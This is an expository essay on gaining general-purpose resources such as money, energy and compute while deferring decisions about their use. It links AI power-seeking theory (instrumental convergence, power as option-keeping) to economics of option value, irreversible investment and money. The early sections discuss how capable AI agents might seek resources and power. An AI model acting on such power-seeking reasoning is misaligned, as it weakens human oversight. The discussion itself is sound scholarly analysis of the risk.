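# Gaining general-purpose resources while putting off decisions about their use

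## The argument and its terms

Money, energy and computing power are *general-purpose resources*, meaning that each is useful for many different ends. An agent (a person, organisation or machine that pursues goals) can usually acquire such a resource first and decide how to use it later, as households do with savings. This practice bears on whether having more options is always good for an agent with limited time or computing power to choose among them. The same question comes up in the debate over whether capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems would seek power.

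Many writers understand power as the ability to achieve many different goals, so on their view having many options is a kind of power. But comparing options takes effort, so an agent with limited computation might do better with fewer. The reply is that an agent can gather general-purpose resources and decide later how to use them, which gives it more options without giving it more to compare today. No single published work seems to state this whole argument. The view of power comes from writing on AI risk, and the reply draws partly on older work about money that was written to answer other questions.

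### Power as a matter of options

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe two people on their way to an airport, one of whom has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down. Levinstein and Rushing say she has more power because she can still reach the airport when something goes wrong. The money matters only because it lets her change her plan. They use "goal robust power" for this ability to achieve a fixed goal as circumstances vary. They distinguish it from goal agnostic power, which belongs to an agent well placed to achieve a wide variety of goals, and from resource control power, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity. The taxi money makes the traveller's plan more robust and would serve many other goals, but it doesn't let her allocate or withhold anything humanity depends on.

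The sense of "power" most directly connected with options is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power this way, gives "money is power" as an example, and proves theorems about when an idealised agent does best by keeping its options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) likewise groups resources, information and keeping one's options open under the heading of power.

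*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that some means, such as resources and survival, help with most final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is whatever an agent wants for its own sake. An AI system built to make paperclips and one built to calculate digits of pi have different final goals, but both need energy and hardware. The standard formulation is in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a critical examination of the thesis, gives the usual examples as self-preservation, preservation of one's desires, self-improvement and resource acquisition. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a thing can be useful for a goal without an agent pursuing it, since agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest to one.

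Tarsney proves that no convergent notion of power can rank every pair of choices without information about the agent's final goals. In the airport example, suppose the 9.15 train has sold out. A traveller with a reserved seat can still take it, while a traveller with only cash can take a taxi instead. Each has an option the other lacks, so we can't say who has more power without knowing what they want.

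### What comparing costs

In Tarsney's model, the agent gets the full value of the best prospect open to it, however many prospects it must choose among. If V(S) is the value of the best option in a set S, then adding an option to S may raise V(S) or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, because the old best option is still there.

Real agents spend time, effort or computation comparing alternatives, and this is their *choosing cost*. Suppose each option's value is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One option is then worth 1/2 on average, and the best of two is worth 2/3. Turner and colleagues use the same figures in an example. The best of *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so each further option adds less than the one before. If the choosing cost is 0.02 per option examined, the agent does best on average by examining six, which leaves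 it with about 0.74. Examining thirty would leave it with about 0.37.

The safer conclusion from this argument is that, past some number, options an agent lacks the resources to compare add nothing for it. The argument does not quite show that they are a burden. An agent with thirty options may examine six and ignore the other twenty-four, which then neither help nor harm it. The ignored options do harm only if ignoring them also has some drawback, perhaps because the agent cannot tell which ones deserve a look. Experiments on people facing very many options offer some evidence of how often that happens.

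Bostrom similarly allows that an agent might prefer to know less, or even to be less intelligent, if knowledge and intelligence take up time, storage or processing. It might also discard part of its own goals if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to affect a decision. His illustration is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom does not apply the point to options, but it extends to them naturally enough. A traveller, for example, might leave behind a timetable that she would otherwise feel bound to study.

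### Available options and the deliberation set

The reply depends on distinguishing two meanings of "options". An agent's *available options* are everything it could do or obtain with what it holds. Its *deliberation set* contains only the alternatives it compares at a given moment. Power, understood as the ability to achieve many goals, depends on available options, while the effort of choosing today depends on today's deliberation set.

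A *reserve* is a stock of a general-purpose resource that its holder has not yet assigned to a use, and *deferral* means leaving that use undecided until later. Not all money is a reserve. The sociologist Simmel, in *Philosophy of money*, observed that a poor person's money is already committed to necessities, and that a holder has latitude only with money beyond that. If the traveller needs her taxi money for tonight's rent, it is not a reserve. *The significance of money* goes further than Simmel in tying money to deferral, and treats purchasing power as the power not to pay, or to buy time.

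An example in *Freedom and Money*, by the philosopher Cohen, illustrates how a reserve can enlarge the set of things its holder could do without enlarging the set she has in view. Cohen imagines a society without money, in which the state issues tickets listing what each person may do, such as plough this field or go to that opera. A more elaborate ticket would list alternative combinations of actions. Cohen argues that a sum of money is in effect "a highly generalized form of such a ...", except that the list isn't printed on it. Only limited knowledge and cognitive capacity stop people from reading off everything a five-pound note permits, and a more powerful mind could do so. Cohen was arguing that poverty is a lack of freedom and was not concerned with the effort of deliberation, but the example also suggests that the gap between the two sets narrows as minds improve. A mind that could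 read the whole list at a glance would have less need to defer decisions to save computation, though it would still be uncertain about future events, such as whether a bus will break down.

We can count the difference using invented prices. Two travellers have each paid the bus fare to the airport and have forty euros besides. Along the way they could buy a taxi ride for forty, or a train ticket, a coach ticket, a meal or a phone charger for twenty each. One traveller keeps her cash, so she can buy nothing, take the taxi, buy any one of the four cheaper things or buy any two of them, which makes 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 = 12 possibilities. The other has already spent hers on non-refundable train and coach tickets, so she has four possibilities. She can use neither ticket, only the train ticket, only the coach ticket, or both. Using both is pointless, but the twelve also include that option.

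| | Forty euros in cash | Train and coach tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Available options on setting out | 12 | 4 |
| Alternatives compared beforehand | 2 (carry the money or leave it at home) | 5 to 12 |
| Alternatives compared if the bus breaks down | 3 (taxi, train, coach) | 2 (train, coach) |

The ticket buyer's range runs from five to twelve, depending on whether she dismisses the meal and the charger without a thought. If a shop on the route starts selling umbrellas for twenty euros, the cash holder's available options rise from twelve to seventeen, even if she doesn't know about it. All these counts assume willing sellers. Money is never enough by itself, as Cohen points out, since a shop may refuse to sell the sweater in its display, and forty euros doesn't help on a road where no taxi stops.

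The cash holder may gain in two ways that are easy to confuse. She has less comparing to do before she leaves, and she can decide after finding out whether the bus has run. The second gain, which comes from being able to decide later with more information instead of committing now, is called *option value*. An agent that could compare a million alternatives instantly would save nothing on comparing but could still gain option value.

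### What makes a good reserve

Money combines several properties that other resources have separately. A resource is *fungible* when its units are interchangeable, so it does not matter which one goes to which use. Identical bolts are fungible but are good for very little except fastening things together. A worker who can cook, drive and keep accounts is useful for many purposes but is not interchangeable with the next worker. Simmel thought such versatility was rare. In his view, labour seldom moves to a different use, and does so less easily the more specialised it is, whereas money can almost always move to another use, at worst with a loss.

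Convention can make a thing fungible. Simmel reports that marten furs served as a means of exchange in ancient Russia, and that as trade developed people stopped caring about the size and quality of the pelts and just counted them. Cohen makes the same observation about modern cash. Someone who swaps ten one-pound coins for a ten-pound note has the same money in a different form, or nearly the same, because a bus conductor who accepts coins may refuse to change the note.

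The conductor's refusal is a matter of *liquidity*, which is how quickly and cheaply a holder can turn a holding into something else. Liquidity is different from durability. Simmel compares fish caught in summer, which the owner can eat at once but which will not be fresh tomorrow, with winter furs, which will still be serviceable months later but are no use until then. Fish sells quickly at a busy market but does not keep, while a house lasts for decades but may take months to sell. Processor time is general-purpose and largely fungible, but unused hours cannot be saved, so an agent that wants computing power in reserve has to hold machines or a claim on somebody else's. Even a resource that keeps perfectly has a *holding cost*, which is what a holder loses by leaving a resource unspent, whether through forgone returns, decay or the expense of protecting it.

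### Three claims about the same forty euros

Someone who recommends carrying the cash might be making any of three claims. The first is that the traveller need not decide this morning what to spend it on. The second is that the traveller can judge this morning whether the money is worth carrying, without listing what it could buy. The third is that the eventual decision will take little effort. These claims sound alike, but some have much more support than others.

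Almost by definition, the traveller need not decide this morning how to spend her reserve, since money with a settled use would not be a reserve. The claim is still partly empirical, because it assumes that there are resources which will keep until she needs them and which sellers will then accept.

Whether the traveller can judge the money's worth without listing what she might buy is a separate question. Levinstein and Rushing give some reason to think she can. A chess player takes control of the centre of the board long before she can see how she will win, and a student who wants a job in technology takes a computer science degree while many later steps are still unclear. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an explanatory article on AI alignment, gives a starker case, in which a highly capable player at the start of an immensely complicated game must choose between gathering more resources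 later and never gathering any. An onlooker can guess the choice without knowing the player's plans. But the traveller must also settle on an amount. Ten euros will not pay for the taxi, and four hundred would be a worry to carry. To pick a figure between them, she needs some idea of fares and of how often buses fail, so she is already making a comparison, though a smaller one than going through every possible purchase. Levinstein and Rushing also hold that an agent must be able to estimate how plans might go wrong in order to plan robustly. Arbital warns that an option can achieve a goal and still be worse than an alternative. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get a person to San Francisco, but so would paying $400. Similarly, keeping cash in reserve may be better than having nothing and still be worse than buying tickets with it.

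How much effort the later decision takes depends on what has happened by then. A breakdown narrows the options, since the traveller now needs a ride and can forget about lunch. On most mornings the bus runs and she never has to compare anything. If it fails on one trip in twenty, waiting saves her effort on average as long as comparing options at the roadside takes less than twenty times the effort of comparing them at home. It might take that much if the taxi queue is long, check-in closes in forty minutes, and her phone is flat, so that she has to consider a charger again. A bad choice made in a hurry can also make her miss the flight.

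## Why it can pay to wait before committing

Economists have studied option value mostly in firms deciding whether to invest. A firm that builds a factory can rarely get its money back, and economists call such an investment *irreversible*. They have found that a firm should sometimes delay an irreversible project even when it expects the project to make money.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, traces irreversibility mainly to specialised equipment. A steel plant can only make steel, so when demand for steel falls, the plant loses value for every possible buyer. But even general-purpose purchases can be hard to reverse. Office equipment, cars and computers are useful in almost any industry, yet even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. Pindyck also notes that a firm sometimes cannot wait, in which case deferral has no value to it. This can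 happen when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or when a patent or mineral lease is about to expire.

### Where the idea comes from

Hart (1937), in *Anticipations, Business Planning, and the Cycle*, argued that uncertainty leads businesses to plan flexibly, and that uncertainty about capital markets leads them to hold liquid assets. In a 1942 essay, *Risk, Uncertainty and the Unprofitability of Compounding Probabilities*, Hart objected to merging all the forecasts one might later hold into a single forecast and planning for that. A planner who will know more before acting can do better by keeping the forecasts separate. For example, a firm that expects demand for either 100 or 300 units might build a plant for 200, which would be the wrong size in both cases. If it waited until it knew the demand, it could build the right size. Leijonhufvud (1984), in *Hicks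 on Time and Money*, treats Hart's essay as a forerunner of the economist John Hicks's later work on flexibility.

Two 1974 papers studied irreversible choices by governments. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wild area. A planner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but development is irreversible. They showed that if the planner will learn more about the benefits, even a planner indifferent to risk should count the loss of the option to preserve against developing now. Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too readily.

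### A factory that can wait a year

The best-known illustration comes from the standard book on the subject, *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994). A firm can build a factory now for 1,600. The factory will make one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for 200 today, but next year the price will move to either 300 or 100, with equal chances, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a payment due in a year is worth 1/1.1 of its amount today, and an endless yearly income starting next year is worth ten times the yearly payment.

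If the firm builds now, it earns 200 at once and an average of 200 a year afterwards, which is worth 200 + 2,000 = 2,200. Subtracting the cost leaves 600. Business schools usually teach managers to invest whenever the expected income is worth more than the cost, and a manager who followed this rule would build.

But the firm could wait a year and build only if the price rises. The factory would then be worth 3,300 (300 at once and 3,000 for later income), giving a gain of 1,700 next year, or 1,545 in today's terms. If the price falls, the factory would be worth only 1,100, so the firm would not build it. Each outcome has a one-half chance, so the plan is worth about 773. A university lecture on energy markets, *TIØ 1*, gives the same two results. Pindyck had earlier used the same example with every price and cost halved, and got 300 for building now and 386 for waiting.

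A further plan, in which the firm decides today to build next year whatever happens to the price, helps to explain the difference.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Build now | 600 |
| Build next year whatever the price | 545 |
| Wait, then build only if the price rises | 773 |

Delay by itself loses the firm about 55, because it misses 200 of income in the first year and saves only 145 by paying for the factory later. Being able to choose after seeing the price adds 227, so the firm gains about 173 by waiting. This net gain is the option value, though economists sometimes use that name for other amounts in the table. Pindyck's "value of the option to invest" is the whole 773, which is what someone should be willing to pay for the right to build. Arrow and Fisher's "quasi-option value" corresponds to the 227 from learning.

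Pindyck also counts the right that the firm gives up by building, worth 773, as part of the factory's cost. The full cost is then 1,600 + 773 = 2,373, which is more than the 2,200 the factory is worth. The firm should instead build at once if construction costs less than about 1,283, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88 per cent.

The advantage of waiting does not depend on a wish to avoid risk. Pindyck imagines that the firm can sell widgets in advance on a futures market at next year's expected price, which would protect it completely against price changes. Building now would then be a safe investment, but it would still be worth 600, and waiting would still be better.

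Pindyck applies this reasoning to oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and future prices seemed harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases and other oil-bearing land while spending less on developing it. An undeveloped lease is a right to drill later, and greater uncertainty makes that right more valuable and gives its owner more reason to wait. The episode fits the theory, but Pindyck does not test this explanation against others.

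### Why only bad news counts

Only part of a firm's forecast affects its decision to invest now or wait. Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied how firms weigh the extra returns from committing early against the information they gain by waiting. His 1980 working paper of the same title says that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake.

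In the factory example, delay costs 55. There is a one-half chance that the price will fall, in which case a firm that has already built will have paid 1,600 for a factory worth 1,100. That loss of 500 next year is equivalent to 455 today, so waiting avoids an expected loss of 227. This is more than the cost of delay, so the firm should wait. The higher price of 300 is not needed for this calculation. In the table below, waiting means building next year only if the price rises.

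| Next year's price (equal chances) | Build now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or 100 | 600 | 773 | Wait, by 173 |
| 3,000 or 100 | 14,100 | 14,273 | Wait, by 173 |
| 300 or 50 | 350 | 773 | Wait, by 423 |
| 160 or 140 | 100 | 73 | Build, by 27 |

Raising the good price tenfold makes the factory far more valuable but doesn't change the gain from waiting. If the price goes up, the firm ends up with a factory under either plan, and the only difference is a year's delay. Lowering the bad price makes waiting much more attractive. In the last row, the factory would still be worth 1,540 at a price of 140, only 60 less than it cost, and that loss is too small to be worth waiting to avoid. As Bernanke points out, a firm may therefore be right to start a project with a small expected profit today and put off one with an enormous expected profit. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*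 likewise finds that changes in a firm's prospects can leave the point at which it invests unchanged if they affect only sufficiently high profits.

"Bad news" has a broader meaning for the holder of a general-purpose resource. It includes any news that would make the holder want the money back, and discovering a better use can do that as easily as the failure of the original plan. The firm's 1,600 has only one use in the example, apart from earning interest. The traveller's forty euros have several, so learning that the coach is faster than the train is bad news for someone who has already bought a train ticket.

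### Flexible positions and expected learning

*Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) gives a general account of both liquid assets and delayed investments. An agent takes a first position, learns something, and may then move to another position at a cost. One position is more flexible than another if, for any limit on the cost of moving, the agent can reach every later position it could have reached from the other. Because this definition compares which positions the agent can reach, not how many, it leaves some pairs unranked, such as the reserved train seat and the taxi money.

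Jones and Ostroy relate the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive, and use the idea to build a simple model of why people hold money. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Liquidity as Flexibility*. A small invented example illustrates the reasoning. An agent can hold money or one of two assets, A and B. Either asset pays *r* in the first period, while money pays nothing. In the second period one asset will pay 1 and the other 0, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the good one. Between the two periods the agent receives a signal that favours A or B and is right with probability (1 + *p*)/2, so it is no better than a coin toss if *p* is 0 and always right if *p* is 1. Exchanging money for either asset is free, but switching from one asset to the other costs *c*.

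Money is more flexible than asset A here. Someone who holds money can switch to A or B without spending anything on the switch, while someone who holds A needs *c* to switch to B.

An agent that starts with money and buys the asset the signal points to gets (1 + *p*)/2 on average. An agent that starts with an asset and switches when the signal points to another gets *r* + (1 + *p*)/2 − *c*/2, because it switches half the time. An agent that buys an asset and keeps it regardless of the signal gets *r* + 1/2. The averages below use *r* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.3.

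| Plan | Good signal (*p* = 0.6) | Poor signal (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold money, then buy the favoured asset | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Buy an asset, switch if the signal is against it | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Buy an asset and keep it | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Holding money is best when the signal is good, and keeping an asset is best when the signal is poor. Somebody who buys an asset at the start has a one-in-two chance of receiving a signal against it. That person can then pay *c* to switch, or keep the asset and accept a chance of success that is lower by *p*. The loss is the smaller of these two amounts and occurs half the time, so holding money gains half the smaller of *c* and *p* but gives up *r*. Holding money is therefore better only if *c* and *p* are both more than twice *r*. Once *p* is greater than *c*, a better signal does not increase the advantage of holding money, because the asset holder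 can also use the signal by switching.

Flexibility has no value in several cases. If the agent expects to learn nothing, it has no reason to change its mind. If switching is free, an asset is as flexible as money and also pays *r*. Even accurate information is useless if it could not change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent starts out 90 per cent sure that A is the good asset, and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. After a signal for B, A is still about 69 per cent likely to be the good asset, so the agent will buy A whatever the signal. It would do better to buy A at the start and collect the extra 0.1.

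Ignorance gives an investor a reason to wait only if it is likely to lessen soon. Bernanke illustrates this with an urn of black and white marbles, in which the proportion of white marbles represents the investor's estimate of the chance that conditions are favourable. The investor adds a white marble after each favourable observation and a black marble after each unfavourable one. An investor with two white marbles out of four and an investor with twenty out of forty both put the chance at one half, but one favourable observation raises the first investor's estimate to 60 per cent and the second's only to about 51. The first investor therefore has more to gain by waiting, and Bernanke proves that, in a model of this kind, investors with fewer marbles make smaller irreversible investments.

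Bernanke also describes an economy in which people hold something very like a reserve. The economy imports energy, and the exporting countries have just formed a cartel that may or may not last. People can put their resources into machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it, but they cannot later convert one kind into the other. They can also leave the resources idle, which produces nothing but lets them switch to either kind of machine at any time without loss. Bernanke finds that investment can collapse while people wait to see whether the cartel survives, even though in every period some kind of machine seems a better holding than idle resources.

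The people in Bernanke's economy are neutral towards risk, and his general result holds even for investors who enjoy it. Dislike of risk does not explain why money is attractive in the two-asset case either, since the figures there are plain averages. Someone who cared only about the worst outcome would keep an asset, which gives at least 0.1, because an agent who holds money and then follows a wrong signal ends up with 0.

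### When to stop waiting

In the factory example, all the news arrives after one year, so the firm knows when its wait will end. Usually news keeps coming, and the firm needs a rule for when to stop waiting. Pindyck describes one that McDonald and Siegel derived in 1986. The value of the finished project, *V*, rises and falls unpredictably, while the cost of building it, *I*, stays fixed. The firm should build when *V* first reaches a threshold, *V*\*.

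The threshold follows from the value of the right to build, which Pindyck shows to be *aV*^β, where *a* and β are constants and β is greater than 1. At the threshold this right must be worth exactly what the firm gets by using it, *V*\* − *I*. The two values must also be rising at the same rate there, since otherwise the firm could do better by choosing a slightly different threshold. Putting the two conditions together gives β(*V*\* − *I*) = *V*\*, and therefore

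*V*\* = β*I*/(β − 1).

The threshold is always higher than the cost. How much higher depends on the interest rate *r*, on how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year (its volatility, σ), and on δ, the share of the project's value that the firm forgoes each year by not owning it. The formula for β is

β = 1/2 − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √[((*r* − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2*r*/σ²].

With an interest rate of 4 per cent, the thresholds come out as follows.

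| Volatility (σ) | Forgone each year (δ) | Build when the project is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 times its cost |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8 times its cost |
| 20% | 8% | 1.4 times its cost |

Pindyck considers volatility of 20 or 30 per cent conservative for many projects, so the usual advice to invest as soon as a project is worth more than its cost can be badly wrong. But in this model the firm eventually builds only because it loses returns while it waits. If it lost none, it would never build, however valuable the project became. When the lost returns are very large, the threshold for investing falls back towards the cost of the project.

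Nishimura and Ozaki's *Liquidity Preference and Knightian Uncertainty* (2014) derives a similar rule for cash. In their model, a fund manager receives an income each period, sees the return on offer, and can invest only the cash she already has. She does best to invest all of it if the return is above a threshold and none of it otherwise. They call cash an "enabler" of the option to wait, extending the idea they find in Jones and Ostroy.

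In their model, the threshold depends on the kind of uncertainty the manager faces. Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and every future period will offer a return of either 2.4 or 1.6 per unit invested, with equal chances. She will take 2.4 when it comes and wait again if she sees 1.6. If *R* is what a unit of cash is worth to her when she waits, then 1.1*R* = 1/2 × 2.4 + 1/2 × *R*, so *R* is 2.0. This is her threshold, so she should turn down an offer of 1.9 today. If the possible returns are 2.8 and 1.2, which have the same average but are further apart, the threshold rises to about 2.3. Now suppose the returns are again 2.4 and 1.6, but she knows only that the chance of the higher one is between 30 and 70 per cent. If she is cautious and judges each plan by the least favourable chance, the threshold falls to 1.8, and she accepts 1.9.

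So a cautious agent who does not know the odds may commit sooner. That depends on the manager knowing exactly what today's investment will return. The firm with the factory does not know this, because the unknown price affects the factory's return whether the firm builds now or later. If the firm also assumes a 30 per cent chance of the higher price, building now is worth 200 and waiting about 464, so the advantage of waiting grows from 173 to 264.

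### Learning more or thinking less

In all these models the agent waits to learn something about the world, and waiting does not save it any thought. To find that waiting is worth 773, the firm must first work out what it would do at a price of 300 and at a price of 100. Bernanke's method starts from the last period in which the project is available, finds the best choice for every state of information the investor might then be in, and works back one period at a time to the present. If one of two things can happen each year for ten years, there are 1,024 possible histories to consider. Pindyck's longer version of the factory example needs far fewer cases, because a rise followed by a fall leads to the same price as a fall followed by a rise, leaving only eleven possible prices after ten years. But the firm still has to plan for all of them before it can decide whether to wait.

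A threshold makes the daily decision easy because the firm only has to compare the project's value with one number. But someone first has to calculate that number, which means considering the whole range of possible futures. The economist David Kreps's formula, which values a set of options by the best choice under each possible future taste, also takes all of them into account. An agent could avoid that work by borrowing a threshold or using a rule of thumb, but then it would be relying on something these models do not explain.

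The two-asset case does not justify putting off a decision only because thinking takes effort. If the signal carries no information, holding money is worth 0.50, while buying an asset at random is worth 0.60 and also takes no thought. Deferral is worthwhile only if the agent will be in a better position to choose later than it is now.

Leijonhufvud describes a more basic difficulty, which occupied Hicks for much of his career. In the most complete version of standard economic theory, everyone decides at the start what to do in every possible circumstance. Nobody has any transactions left to make afterwards, so money has no natural place. Hicks made room for it by supposing that people leave some decisions "until they know better", and he thought they find their own wants hardest to foresee. Leijonhufvud acknowledges that the usual mathematics of finding the best plan does not easily accommodate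 people who know they will learn something but cannot say, even in terms of probabilities, what it will be. A traveller who carries cash in case something comes up, without knowing what, is in much the same position.

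## What money saves its holder

The economics of waiting assumes that thinking takes no effort, so it cannot show whether people who hold money have less to think about. Economists who study money as a *medium of exchange*, something people accept in payment because they expect to pass it on, have looked more closely at effort. Their work suggests that money can leave people with fewer trades to arrange, less to find out about the people and goods they deal with, and fewer decisions to make in advance. Only the last of these involves putting off a choice, and the best proofs are about arranging trades.

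### Fewer trades to arrange

The nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras pictured a market with a separate trading post for every pair of goods. Starr (1999) points out in *Why is there Money?* that *m* goods then need *m*(*m* − 1)/2 posts. If one of the goods is money and people trade everything else only for that, they need just *m* − 1. With 1,000 goods, that means 999 posts instead of 499,500. In Starr's model, the cost per trade can fall as a post gets busier. People then move to the busy posts, which lowers the cost there further, until all trade goes through a single money.

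The saving goes mostly to the economy as a whole. Under barter, someone with only apples to sell can choose among 999 posts, one for each good she might want in exchange. With money, she can sell apples at one post and buy other goods at 998, again 999 in total. She gains more if she has several things to sell. With ten kinds of goods, she would have 9,900 posts to consider under barter and 999 with money.

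Money can shorten the search for a trading partner, though it does not reduce the number of exchanges. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that it seems to double the trouble, because people have to sell and then buy. But under barter a trader must find someone who both has what she wants and wants what she has, which Jevons called a double coincidence. *The Transactions Role of Money* (Ostroy and Starr, 1990) describes the economist Robert Jones's calculation of how long that can take. Suppose traders meet at random, and one in a thousand wants apples while one in a thousand offers a particular book. An apple seller who wants the book will need a million meetings on average to find someone who does both. If one trader in ten wants salt and one in ten offers it, swapping apples for salt takes 10,000 meetings on average, and swapping salt for the book takes another 10,000. Trading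 through salt therefore takes one-fiftieth as many meetings as trading directly.

### Why barter needs a coordinator

Barter can fail even when everybody is sure to meet everybody else. *Money and the Decentralization of Exchange* (Ostroy and Starr, 1974) begins with a professor who pays for a hotel room with a copy of a textbook he wrote. The hotel keeper trades the book to a distributor for soap, and it then passes through a detergent manufacturer, a shareholder and the shareholder's son before it reaches a student who needs it. The hotel keeper would be unlikely to accept the book unless he knew that the manufacturer would take it from the distributor.

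In Ostroy and Starr's model, prices are already fixed and all the traders know exactly what they want to buy and sell. Total planned purchases equal total planned sales for every good. Each pair of traders meets exactly once. Neither trader can hand over more than she has, and the goods they swap must be equal in value. Ostroy and Starr ask whether there is a rule for what each pair should swap that leaves everyone with what they planned.

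Ostroy and Starr show that a suitable rule always exists if it can use information about all the traders. To find it, they divide everyone's wants into chains. Suppose Ann has apples that Ben wants, Ben has bread that Cora wants, Cora has cheese that Dan wants, and Dan has dates that Ann wants. No two of them can make a swap that suits both. But if Ann and Cora first exchange apples for cheese, although neither wants what she gets, Cora will have the apples Ben wants and Ben the bread she wants. Ann will have the cheese Dan wants and Dan the dates she wants. The swap splits the chain of four into two pairs who can satisfy each other. Ostroy and Starr prove that a swap between any two members of a chain always splits it into shorter chains, so the process can continue until everyone is satisfied.

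Traders have difficulty knowing when to make a swap that gives neither of them what they want. Suppose that Ben and Dan meet at the same time as Ann and Cora, and that no item can be divided. Exactly one pair has to swap, because if both do or neither does, the remaining meetings cannot get everyone what they want. Yet both pairs are in the same position, with neither person holding anything the other wants.

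Four traders could perhaps settle this with a convention. Ostroy and Starr prove that with five traders and four goods, no rule works in every case if it relies only on what the two people at a meeting know, even if they know each other's names, wants and past trades. Their proof uses two economies that look identical to one pair of traders. In one, the pair must make up any difference in value with goods the receiver doesn't want, but in the other they must not, so whatever they do will be wrong in one of the two.

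Money removes the problem if each trader starts with enough to pay for all her planned purchases. Each pair exchanges whatever one has to spare and the other wants, and they settle any difference in money. Ann sells her apples when she meets Ben and buys dates when she meets Dan, without knowing anything about Cora. Traders can do without money if one of them has a large enough stock of everything to act as a clearing house, or if they have more time. According to Ostroy and Starr's later account, trading without money can satisfy at least half of the outstanding demand in each round of meetings, so less than 1 per cent would remain after seven rounds.

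This is a strong reason to carry money, but not to carry a reserve, because the traders have chosen all their purchases before the first meeting and every coin already has a use. Although money saves them from having to know strangers' plans, they still have to plan their own purchases.

Kidney exchanges are a real case of coordination without money. Buying a kidney is illegal in the United States, so a patient whose willing donor is incompatible may swap donors with other patients. All the operations in a cycle of swaps must happen at the same time, because a donor cannot sign a binding contract and might back out. Exchanges therefore keep the cycles short. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm proved in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (2007) that deciding whether such cycles can cover every patient is NP-complete when the longest permitted cycle has three or more patients, so a fast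 method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of hard problems. Fast methods are available if exchanges allow only two-way swaps or put no limit on cycle length.

Abraham and colleagues solved realistic cases even though the problem is NP-complete. Their algorithm could handle pools of more than 10,000 patients, and a pool of only 5,000 can contain 400 million cycles of two or three. *Fast Optimal Clearing of Capped-Chain Barter Exchanges* (2016) describes later methods of the same general type that working exchanges have used. In his lecture slides *Kidney exchanges*, Conitzer imagines a version with money, in which patients make bids and donors name their prices. A patient would then need only a compatible donor whose price she could pay, whether or not anyone wanted her own donor's kidney.

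Kidney exchange only partly resembles Ostroy and Starr's model. Its computation is hard because cycle length is limited, and the traders in their model face no such limit. A coordinator who knew everyone's wants could divide those wants into chains in fewer steps than the number of traders multiplied by the number of goods. Barter in the model fails because the traders lack information, and it would fail however well they could calculate.

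The kidney data also suggest that barter works better when each trader would accept many of the things on offer. In simulated pools of 100 patients, two-way swaps could match 40 patients on average, and cycles of any length could match 53. In pools of 10,000, two-way swaps could match about 5,470 and cycles of any length about 5,590. Each patient in the larger pools could accept about 2,400 of the donors, so double coincidences were common. They would be much rarer among people who each wanted one particular thing out of a thousand.

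### Less to find out

Brunner and Meltzer (1971), in *The Uses of Money*, start from the fact that information about goods and terms of exchange takes resources to acquire, and that some people have more of it than others. To trade what she has for what she wants, a person must plan a sequence of exchanges, which they call a transaction chain. Planning takes fewer resources when the chain goes through a familiar and widely accepted asset, because she has fewer goods and trading partners to learn about.

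In *Why Money?* (1977), Armen Alchian argued that people came to use money because of the difficulty of judging goods, rather than the rarity of double coincidences. Suppose a man with oil wants a diamond but can't tell a good diamond from a bad one, and the diamond's owner knows nothing about oil. A dealer who understands oil could inspect it easily, but if the dealer pays in diamonds, the man still has to judge a diamond. If the dealer pays in something everyone recognises, the man can take it to a diamond dealer with a reputation to protect. Ostroy and Starr's proof makes the difficulty of judging goods hard to accept as the whole explanation, because barter fails in their proof even though the traders recognise every good perfectly.

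Money also saves sellers from checking a buyer's history. Ostroy and Starr imagine a man who asks for a candy bar because he just gave somebody two bottles of wine. He gave up the wine because that person claimed to have given someone else a bushel of wheat. To be sure the man deserved the candy bar, a shopkeeper would have to investigate all these earlier deals. Payment in money is evidence that he is bearing the cost himself. Ostroy and Starr add that electronic accounts could serve the same purpose if an agency monitored them and could punish people who overspent.

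These savings go mainly to the person who receives money. Someone who sells a used car for cash has little to inspect, but the buyer still has to find out whether the car is any good. Goods are also easier to compare when all their prices are in one unit, but nobody has to hold that unit. Ostroy and Starr note that people could quote prices in pounds of salt and pay with something else.

### Fewer decisions to make in advance

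Several economists have argued that if people knew the future, they would not keep cash. In *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, Murray Rothbard imagines a world in which everyone is certain of the future. A man who knows he will want to spend money in six months lends it out until exactly that day. Since everyone does the same, nobody holds money for longer than an instant. Rothbard concludes that cash is useful because its owner does not know what he will spend it on, or exactly when.

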